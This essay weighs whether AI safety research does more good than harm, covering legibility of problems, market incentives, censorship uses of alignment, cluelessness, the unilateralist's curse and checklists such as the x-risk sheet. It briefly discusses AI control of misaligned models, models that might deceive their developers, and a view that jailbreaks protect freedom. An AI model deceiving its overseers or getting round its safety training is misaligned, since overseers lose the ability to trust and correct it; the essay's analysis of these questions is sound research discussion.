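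Other kinds of safety research work only if developers show restraint. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the highest level of capability it can handle. Tests for dangerous capabilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of AI progress warn the developer that it is about to exceed that level, but the warning is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping. Methods for controlling a misaligned model have a similar weakness, because most researchers expect them to work only up to some level of capability.

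A researcher should ask whether the developer would have held back without her work. If it would have gone ahead at full speed, a method that makes the system safer keeps its full benefit, but a test that reveals danger does almost nothing. If the developer would have held back, the test may stop a bad release, but the developer may respond to the safety method by taking more risk, which offsets part of the benefit. Trammell suggested putting more effort into such tests, or into policy that both raises safety and limits capabilities. In his model with k = 1 and S = 4, a law that kept C at 1 would raise the chance of survival from 47% to 78%.

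The commenter also thought that much technical safety work, besides adding to S, helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. That agreement matters because the developer that worries least is the most likely to press ahead.

### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, based an argument on the fact that executives can see some dangers and not others. He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it and so are unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. For example, most AI companies would not knowingly release a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without solving it. Dai gave no examples of illegible problems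 in the essay because most readers would dismiss them as unreal, but he later published a list. When a commenter asked which problems could not wait until after advanced AI exists, he pointed to unsolved questions about morality.

Dai argued that work on legible problems, which developers can already see, has low or even negative expected value, because it removes what was delaying deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Suppose that a developer will deploy as soon as it has solved a legible problem, which will take four years, and that an illegible problem will take six. It will deploy two years before the illegible problem is solved. If a researcher solves the legible problem a year sooner, that gap grows to three years. If she instead convinces the developer that the illegible problem is real, it will wait until both are solved. This is why Dai considered making a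 problem legible almost as good as solving it. He added that work on an illegible problem can go from net positive to net negative once the problem becomes legible, if others are still illegible, and that researchers should be ready to move on when this happens.

Several commenters doubted that visible safety problems stop developers from deploying. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal with its "MechaHitler" posts. If the developer in the example will deploy after three years whatever happens, faster progress on the visible problem makes the system safer and does not bring deployment forward. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problems that would delay deployment. His argument remains valid in those cases, but there may be very few of them. On the other hand, current models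 are not dangerous enough to show what companies would do with one they thought could kill everybody.

Another commenter applied the same test to Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's essay. The commenter argued that an inadequate model spec (the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave) is very unlikely to make the company slow down. Without Carlsmith's work, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. This argument seems right for most work that improves a product but doesn't determine whether the company can release it.

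Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledged. People may come to understand a vague problem because researchers try to solve it. Repeated failure can also be a reason for caution, for example if every new defence against misuse breaks within weeks. A problem can also be obvious to safety researchers but not to a minister. One commenter thought this explained much of the disagreement. Many safety researchers believe that executives don't yet understand the technical problems they work on but will by the time it matters, so solutions are worth having ready. Dai is less confident that decision-makers will ever notice the philosophical problems.

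Dai raised the remaining objection himself when summarising Christiano's defence of RLHF. Researchers may have to solve the legible problem of aligning current models before they can learn to align much more capable ones, which is less legible. If saving a year on the legible problem also saves two years on the less legible one, the developer deploys after three years instead of four, and the less legible problem takes four years instead of six. The gap between deployment and a solution then shrinks from two years to one. Dai doubted some details of this dependency, and asked whether there were even less legible problems that people could work on more safely. One commenter replied that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has just become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Another complained that work on legible problems often makes the less legible ones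 worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

### Safety that the market supplies

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, made a broader case against alignment work. He argued that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it makes available, whether to people or to the AI itself. A system far better than people at science might discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nobody knows whether any exist, but he suspects they do.

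If so, aligning one company's system offers little protection, because armies, open-source developers and people with bad aims will want systems without the same restrictions. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Companies will pay for alignment because customers, governments and the press demand it. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". It makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner, while few people have a commercial reason to pay for the defences and institutions that would help everyone survive them. He compares this with fire protection, on which the United States spent about $273 billion in 2014. Much of that protection was built into buildings, and safer matches could not have replaced it.

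According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), markets supply safety well when accidents harm customers quickly and customers can see the cause. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist abuse in 2016, the embarrassment gave other developers a reason to prevent the same thing. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people other than the customers, as with air pollution.

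Nielsen concluded that an additional researcher should almost never work on market-supplied safety, and should prefer governance, slowing AI down or building defences outside the companies. He also wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hoped he was wrong.

These conclusions depend on different assumptions about what would have happened without the researcher. If the company would have hired someone else to do the same work, an alignment researcher there may be wasting her talent, but she isn't doing much harm. She can have made extinction more likely only if she gave the company something it would otherwise have lacked or got later, which would mean the market was not fully supplying that work. Nielsen could answer that alignment researchers as a group have sped up AI even if any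 one of them was replaceable. That may be true, but a person deciding whether to take a job can change only her own contribution.

Under Nielsen's account of markets, companies could also neglect some alignment work. Customers notice a chatbot that insults them, but not a model that behaves well every day and would deceive its developer in some rare situation. That deception could harm everybody. Dai calls much the same problems illegible. Nielsen believes that nearly all the technical alignment work at leading companies serves their business goals, but he didn't measure the share. A researcher can check whether her own project does by asking if a company would pay for it even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

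The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in control of the world, everyone's fate depends on its alignment. Nielsen agreed that alignment would matter in that case, but called it one part of the larger goal of making the world safe. He thought alignment work so far had probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that a single system would dominate. An aligned superintelligence might also refuse to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle, and help defend against people who develop them. This would work only if aligned systems stayed ahead of unrestricted ones, which Nielsen doubts they can do without much better governance.

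### When only cautious companies adopt safety measures

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research can help the most reckless AI companies take the lead, because companies respond to it differently. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Without regulation, safety measures are optional, so when researchers show that developers need another safeguard, cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies then have better models, which attract investors and help build the next models, so their lead grows.

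According to the essay, cautious companies would have a better chance of keeping up if safety research were weak, since they would add only the safeguards they developed themselves. The best outcome combines strong research with a government that makes everyone use it. The essay therefore recommends moving people and money into lobbying and policy.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is uneven. The online essay *Have we already lost* reports that many companies followed Anthropic in publishing policies on when they would continue to deploy powerful models, but that many of these policies were much less strict. Some never mention ending deployment, and xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026.

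It is less clear that caution makes a company fall behind. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* treats this as perhaps its weakest premise and acknowledges that the top companies had similar capabilities despite their different standards. Business customers may prefer a careful supplier, and a reckless company may lose months to an accident. The essay's main evidence for the premise is that Anthropic lost government business after a dispute with the US Department of Defense. But that dispute was over what Anthropic would allow customers to do with its models, and no safety paper by an outsider caused it.

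A cautious company would have tested its models even without the outside research. Suppose it already spends six weeks on safety tests for each new model. If a researcher finds a way to do them equally well in two, her work helps the company catch up. If she instead shows that it needs another month of tests, it may lose ground, unless it decides it can't spare the time, in which case her finding has little effect. The argument is therefore a reason to make safety measures quicker as well as compulsory.

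### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Some developers, or the governments that control them, want to use alignment methods for harmful purposes. A 2026 ICML position paper by Ball and Hackemann traces how censors can use these methods at each stage of building a model. A developer can filter the training data, which is expensive but keeps the knowledge out of the model. It can train the finished model to refuse, which costs less but leaves knowledge that users can sometimes get at. Or it can add hidden instructions and output filters, which are cheap and easy to change.

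They found examples of all three. Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove politically sensitive material from training data. Chatbots such as DeepSeek's refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners can also control a model's answers. After Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, xAI appears to have used Grok's hidden instructions to change the views it expresses.

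Without alignment research, the governments involved would still have censored AI. China blocked Western models, and it controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed. Western models show some self-censorship when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censors had already shaped the text they learned from. But a keyword filter blocks harmless questions and misses banned ones that have been rephrased, while a well-trained model can refuse one subject and still help with homework. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values", so companies without good alignment methods might have had to offer a much worse chatbot or none. The methods probably made chatbots more useful to Chinese users and also made their government's censorship more precise.

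Most of this has already happened by the time a researcher decides on a new project. The basic methods are public, and she is responsible only for what her improvement adds. Ball and Hackemann point out that more accurate filters make censorship more effective. They also discuss a libertarian view of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. On this view, jailbreaks protect freedom, much like virtual private networks that let people reach blocked websites. If that is right, even research on robustness carries some risk of misuse, because the methods that stop people from tricking a model into explaining how to build a bomb may also stop them from getting it to describe a massacre that a censor wants hidden.

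Ball and Hackemann proposed public tests that would show what information each model suppresses, even if its developer refuses to cooperate. They also wanted enough competition that people would have an alternative. The tests could help a user in a democracy choose a different chatbot, but they would help someone whose government has blocked the others much less.

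## Deciding when the sign cannot be estimated

A researcher may work through these models and still find that reasonable inputs put her project on either side of zero. Suppose a research programme will lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points if its methods work on later models, and by nothing if they don't. Either way, it speeds up AI enough to add 0.004 points of risk. If a unit is a thousandth of a percentage point and p is the probability that the methods work on later models, the expected net benefit is

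10p − 4 units

The programme is net positive if p is above 40%. The usual advice is to make a best guess at p and act on it. The researcher guesses 45%, gets +0.5 units and goes ahead. Her colleague has read the same papers, guesses 35%, gets −0.5 and would drop the programme. Neither has evidence that favours her own figure over the other, so critics call the decision arbitrary. Defenders of best guesses answer that she has to do something, and any choice amounts to a bet on p.

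### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that nobody can tell which of two actions has better consequences overall. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms. In simple cases, the unknown effects are equally likely either way. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays a few passers-by, which changes which children they later conceive, and one of those children may become a dictator. Effects like these probably matter far more than the help does. But walking past is just as likely to produce a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel out in expected value.

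In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments don't mirror each other, so a donor can't assume that they cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thought.

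Most doubts about safety research are of the complex kind, because researchers have to weigh kinds of evidence that they can't convert into each other. For example, the argument that a new alignment method will make a company take more risks rests partly on studies of racing drivers, while the argument that it will prevent accidents rests on tests of current models.

Greaves pointed out that many ordinary decisions have the same structure, such as which job to take, whether to have children, or whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools. Most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. She thought this might mean that paralysis over charity is also unreasonable, or that her account had missed its real cause.

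### Ranges of probabilities

Some philosophers think that a person with evidence this weak should keep every probability the evidence allows, rather than settle on one. If the researcher can only say that p lies between 20% and 70%, her programme is worth between −2 and +3 units, and she needs a rule for deciding from a range of values.

| Rule | What it recommends for the programme |
|---|---|
| Best guess (here 45%) | Do it |
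| Liberal: allow an option unless another is better under every probability | Either choice is allowed |
| Restrictive: allow an option only if no other is better under any probability | Neither choice is allowed |
| Supervaluational: an option is clearly allowed only if every probability agrees | No definite answer |
| Worst case: choose the option whose worst value is highest | Drop it |
| Midpoint: choose the option with the higher middle value | Do it |

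Of the liberal, restrictive and supervaluational rules, Greaves thought the supervaluational rule best explained why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, the researcher should be as relaxed as someone choosing between two equally good options. But none of the three rules helps the researcher choose, and Greaves accepted that the sceptics may be right that a rational person simply settles on one probability.

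The worst-case rule gives an answer, but it would reject almost any project that might plausibly do harm. The midpoint rule comes from *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), an essay that criticises the liberal rule, which philosophers usually call maximality. If one option is better than another under 999 probabilities and worse under one, maximality treats the two as incomparable, just as it would if the probabilities were evenly split. Vinding prefers to say that one option is better to some degree, and suggests comparing midpoints as a simple way to measure that degree.

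A judge of the essay competition that Vinding had entered objected that this measure can favour a different option when the same background consequences are added to both. Another judge doubted that anyone can estimate the ends of the range accurately enough. In the example, lowering the top of the range from 70% to 55% moves the midpoint from +0.5 to −0.25 units, so under the rule the programme should be dropped. Vinding replies that a small change to the range moves the midpoint only slightly, whereas under maximality it can turn a firm preference into no preference. That is an advantage, but a researcher whose midpoint is close to zero still bases her choice on a number she can't defend.

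### Consequences nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities is useful only if the researcher knows which outcomes to consider. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might speed up the development of superintelligence to prevent other disasters. DiGiovanni (2025) argued in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that everyone who tries to improve the whole future is in a similar position. They picture many outcomes only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. They also can't treat the outcomes they have thought of as a fair sample, because people notice what interests them, and those who like to act may notice more reasons for acting.

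DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. He considered four kinds of future, in which power goes to rogue AI, to benevolent people, to malevolent people, or to none of these. For each one, he guessed its value and how much control research changes its probability. In one calculation, the research lowers the chance of the rogue-AI future by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of the benevolent one by 1 point, the malevolent one by 0.1 and the remaining futures by 0.9. If those futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, respectively, the net effect is

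(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. In a second pair of calculations, the sign depends on whether control research lowers the chance of the rogue-AI future or raises it, as it might by making companies complacent. In a third pair, the research lowers that chance by the same amount both times. The result is positive if benevolent people take over instead, and negative if most of the probability goes to worse alternatives, such as a war that prevents people from settling space. DiGiovanni prefers one option to another only if it does better under every reasonable set of numbers, so he concluded that he couldn't compare control research with doing nothing.

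A researcher who only wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can ignore the first pair, which matters only to someone who doubts that a future run by benevolent people would be much better than one run by rogue AI. The other two still apply to her, since they concern whether her work makes catastrophe less likely. But DiGiovanni called his numbers wild guesses, and any range that runs from harm to benefit will produce both signs. His calculations show what follows if the ranges should be that wide, and he relies on his argument about unawareness to show that they should be.

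His conclusion gives no reason to abandon safety research either, because it applies equally to abandoning it. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, added that people can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion. He also answered people who would still act on their best guesses:

- The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that unforeseeable harms cancel out against unforeseeable benefits. DiGiovanni replied that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering a new effect should also change what someone expects of those still undiscovered.
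- Gregory Lewis argued that people forecast difficult political events better than chance, so their guesses about which actions do more good are probably better than nothing too. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has direct evidence of success at judging effects on the whole future, and that such guesses may reflect people's biases.
- Carl Shulman rejects ranges because he thinks they lead to worse decisions and predictions. DiGiovanni considers this circular, since anyone who says that a method gives better results on average has already assumed precise probabilities for the situations in which people will use it.

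A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of a philosophy paper, noted that similar arguments would seem to make people clueless about their own interests. DiGiovanni answers this kind of objection by saying that people understand everyday situations much better and have a record of success in them. Lewis's argument also seems most persuasive where forecasters get feedback. A safety researcher can predict whether a company will adopt her method within a year and then find out, but she has no such practice at predicting whether its adoption will make a catastrophe less likely.

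Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggested another approach, which is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. A researcher who builds a filter against online fraud might count the people it protects this year and leave out its effect on AI timelines. The approach favours near-term causes over attempts to shape the distant future. Its main weakness, which Kollin and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It also changes the question from whether the work is net positive to whether the effects the researcher can judge are good.

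### When the most optimistic person decides

If several people can each release the same result, whether it gets released depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful release becomes more likely as the number of people who can release the result grows, even if they all want only the common good and are as prone to pessimism as to optimism.

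Suppose that five researchers have each found a training method that would do more harm than good if published. They judge it independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. In general, if N people each make this mistake with probability p, the chance of release is

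1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten researchers, it is 89%. One example from Bostrom and colleagues is from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

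The opposite problem arises when any one person can stop a release. Suppose the method is beneficial and each researcher has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If all of them must agree to release it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 67%. The table shows the chance of each mistake under different rules.

| Who decides | Harmful method released | Beneficial method withheld |
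|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 20% | 20% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 6% |
| Any one of the five can block it | 0.03% | 67% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should first share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and if the finding is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share the evidence at all. A person who can't consult the others can estimate the result's value assuming she is the only one who wants to release it, and set a higher threshold for release. In their model, when the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The group can also leave the decision to an existing institution, a vote or one member. Even choosing that member by an arbitrary trait, such as height,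 would remove the bias towards release. If the members can't communicate, each can act on how they think a vote would go.

A vote helps much less if the voters make the same mistake. Five researchers who have all learned from the same few essays may be wrong together, and the chance of error then stays near 20% however they vote. Bostrom and colleagues also noted that a vote limited to those able to act may leave out people who saw the danger early and never developed the ability. In AI safety, this would mean asking the people who pursued a risky line of research whether to publish it, but not those who avoided it on principle.

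Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history might seem to count against their advice, since mavericks were responsible for a good deal of progress. They gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated this argument and suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also thought that past scholars were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for being original and first, which makes the curse more of a danger for them.

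Even a sound decision to hold back gains only the time until someone else publishes the same result.

### Practical precautions

Researchers can often avoid choosing between doing a whole project and dropping it. In the first example, suppose that a small trial adds only 0.1 units of risk and reliably shows whether the methods will work on later models. The researcher goes on to the full programme only if they will, for a further net gain of 6 units. The trial is then worth

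6p − 0.1 units

which is between 1.1 and 4.1 units for a p of 20% to 70%. It beats both doing nothing and starting the whole programme under every probability in the range, so all the rules in the earlier table recommend it.

This works only if the trial is informative and causes little acceleration itself. If it discloses half of what makes the method commercially useful, it immediately adds 2 units of risk. Its value then ranges from −0.4 to 3.6 units, and the rules again lead to different choices. A trial on a small model may also reveal little about systems far more capable than today's.

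Outside review lets someone with less at stake look for harms. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for findings that are especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues thought this agreement may have reduced the unilateralist's curse even though it wasn't legally binding. The agreement doesn't cover researchers who post their own work online, as many AI researchers do.

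With staged sharing, a researcher shows a result to a few people before deciding whether to publish it. She can show it to more people later, but she can't take it back from those who have seen it, and any of them could leak it. If ten colleagues each have an independent 5% chance of leaking it, there is about a 40% chance that it gets out. So she should agree with them on how they will decide before she shows them anything. Some organisations go further and keep research private by default, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. Interpretability researchers have argued about whether to publish their results at all.

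Researchers can also commit in advance to how they will handle dangerous findings. Once someone has a striking result, she has an incentive to decide that it is safe so she can publish it. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. An AI safety team could do something similar on a small scale if it wrote down before an experiment which results it would show to outsiders before publishing.

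Funders can screen applications for possible harms as well as benefits, for instance by asking each reviewer to flag any project that might speed up capabilities. They also face the unilateralist's curse, because an applicant whom four funders reject as too risky can still get money from a fifth. Funders would reduce this problem by telling each other, with the applicant's consent, why they turned a project down.

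A funder can tolerate more doubt about each project than a single researcher can, as long as the projects don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the grants are independent, the fund has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that aligning current models helps with later ones, they succeed or fail together and the chance is still 60%. The expected gain from all 100 grants is 20 units, so a single grant that does 20 units of harm would cancel it. Funders therefore have reason to spend most of their screening effort on the few projects that could do unusually great harm.

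### The cost of caution

Precautions also stop good work. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* complained that the slogan about advancing capabilities being close to the worst thing anyone can do "terrifies people out of thinking about AI alignment in novel concrete ways". The commenter believed that this fear had almost certainly held back progress on neglected safety problems more than it had slowed AI. The commenter also thought it did lasting damage to researchers, because people who avoid practical work with deep learning don't learn which ideas they could implement.

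Another commenter replied that harmful capabilities seemed to have advanced more than safety opportunities had been missed, but that this would be hard to study objectively. The first commenter answered that the people advancing capabilities had never cared about the warning, so it had discouraged only those who took it seriously. This objection to the comparison seems right. Total growth in AI capabilities is a poor measure of what caution prevented, because most of that growth came from people who weren't being cautious. It would be better to compare the good and the harm that the abandoned projects would have done, but neither commenter had evidence about that.

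Such evidence is hard to collect because a project that nobody starts produces no paper. Suppose that 100 researchers each consider a programme like the one in the first example, and all of them drop it because the worst case is negative. If the methods would have worked in 45 cases, the field has lost 450 units of benefit and avoided 400 units of harm, a net loss of 50. If they would have worked in only 35, the field is 50 units better off. Nobody can observe how many would have worked, but researchers could keep a list of the projects they dropped and check later whether someone else did the same work and what came of it.

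Waiting for better evidence can be risky too. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* warned that a group that keeps saving its resources until it knows more may become a target for people with political or military power. The more ordinary danger for a safety researcher is that by the time she has narrowed her range of probabilities, companies will have already built the systems she hoped to make safer.

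## Checklists and benchmark measurements

A researcher who can't work out whether her project is net positive can still answer narrower questions, such as whether her method makes a model better at ordinary tasks. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", to help authors answer such questions about their own papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work will affect advanced AI in the long term, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and one is for noting doubts.

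### The questionnaire

Authors start by explaining how their work should reduce existential risk. They list the dangers it affects directly and the background factors it improves, such as the cost of safety features, and describe a future in which it could prevent a large loss of life. They then tick boxes for any weaknesses, such as fragile results, a method that depends on people being reliable, or a loss of performance so large that competing companies would drop the method.

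The six questions on the balance between safety and capabilities are, in short:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- What is one way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
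- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task?
- Does it improve safety by improving other capabilities?

Authors answer the first two questions in writing and the other four by ticking a box. Hendrycks and Mazeika treated a tick as some evidence of a capabilities externality, but not as decisive.

Avoiding capabilities externalities can conflict with developing methods that companies will use. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in one of their example sheets for adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. The classifier becomes harder to fool, but also less accurate on ordinary pictures and much more expensive to train. They counted this as an improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities, and acknowledged that most real-world classifiers don't use the method because of these drawbacks.

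Two of their other examples were their own papers. For one, they built text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally, and sped up a popular software library so that their experiments would finish in a reasonable time. They wrote that the speedup "contributes to general capabilities research", but left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. The other paper was about detecting unusual inputs. They thought it might help models choose which data to learn from, but left the same box empty because it had hardly done so yet. Both decisions were judgements about the counterfactual, and a stricter author could have ticked the box each time.

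### What authors answered and what they measured

*Representation Engineering* (2023) has a completed sheet in its appendix. The paper describes how to find directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness, and how to push the activity along those directions to change the model's behaviour. It claims in the sheet that the work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because the model itself stays fixed. The possible harm it names is complacency, since companies and countries may race harder if people worry less about AI systems that deceive them.

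The paper's measurements complicate its answer about capabilities. The method used a model's internal representation of which answers were correct to choose between options on five ordinary question-answering datasets, covering science, common sense and reading comprehension. It chose more correct answers on all five than prompting the model with the same examples did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the average accuracy of three Llama 2 models rose from 32% under the standard method to between 57% and 61%. The models had learned nothing new, so the answer on the sheet is right if capabilities mean what a model knows. But users care about the answers they get, and by that standard the method improved performance on tasks that capabilities researchers also work on.

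Other researchers later used the approach to improve reasoning. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared a model's activity on reasoning problems with its activity on failed problems or random characters. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it worked on new problems, without further training. Two small models improved slightly on a simple test about who gave something to whom, and a larger one, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved on logic puzzles and school mathematics. An adjustment taken from the logic puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as one taken from mathematics problems, so it may have captured something fairly general. The gains were modest and the models small, which is consistent with the claim that the method brings no broad improvement. But reasoning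 is on the questionnaire's list of general goals, and researchers applied the method to it in less than two years.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents multiple-choice questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and a method for making it unlearn that knowledge. On the sheet, its authors answered that unlearning removes specific capabilities and doesn't improve general ones. Their measurements support this. In a supplementary test, a small model's score on legal questions fell from 57% to 23% after it unlearned law. But its score also fell from 71% to 32% on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, and from 59% to 51% on MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects. Unlearning physics did less damage, lowering the MMLU score by two points.

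The safety benefit is less certain. The researchers wrote on the sheet that the work makes it harder for malicious people to cause a catastrophe. But when the researchers trained a model further on text about cybersecurity, it recovered what it had unlearned, and they acknowledged that anyone who can download a model can do the same. They also worried that the questions could guide attackers.

*The Expertise Problem* (2022) has a more candid sheet. The paper is about how AI should learn from human teachers who know different amounts about different subjects, and its experiments used simulated teachers and simple movement tasks. Its authors hoped that better learning from feedback would help AI keep up on tasks where success is hard to measure, such as alignment research, but wrote that it could also hasten dangerous AI and let people with less expertise train powerful systems. They expected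 such improvements to be net positive but were uncertain. They added that the details of their paper were unlikely to outweigh anyone's strong views about this kind of research in general. This limits what a questionnaire about individual papers can show, because whether a small paper is net positive may depend almost entirely on whether the research programme it belongs to is net positive.

Some checklist answers can't be checked against a paper's measurements because the paper has none. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), which is purely conceptual, argues that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world at the same time. According to its checklist, bad actors could use the framework to misalign AI on purpose, but they already know how to sow discord, so the paper promotes safety more than it hinders it.

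A completed sheet is most useful as a record of what the authors expected, which others can later compare with what happened. The question about possible harms also prompts authors to write down risks, such as complacency, that they would probably have left out of an ordinary paper. But a favourable sheet is weak evidence that the work is net positive. Authors want to publish, they choose whether to fill in a sheet, and by the time it appears in a finished paper it's too late to drop the project. Hendrycks is also a co-author of both *Representation Engineering* and *The WMDP Benchmark*, so those sheets are little evidence of how researchers with no stake in the questionnaire would use it.

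Conferences can require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, but an author who describes a serious harm gains little and may give a reviewer a reason to reject the paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a broader impact statement in every paper in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. Carolyn Ashurst and her co-authors collected the 2020 statements and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

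### Building a capabilities score

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted authors to test each method on both a safety metric and standard measures of capability. This works only if the safety metric measures something other than capability. Both men later helped check this in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities. If a "safety" benchmark mostly measures capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

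Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They used 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions.
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
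3. Find the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its total on this combination.
4. Arrange each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and calculate how closely the ranking of the models on it matches their ranking by capabilities score.

The capabilities score, a single number for each model, captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results and 78.3% in the base models'. So a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Scores for the listed chat models ranged from 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, down to −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

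The correlation in the last step is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capabilities |
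|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider moral | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
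| Human-written jailbreaks | Still refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
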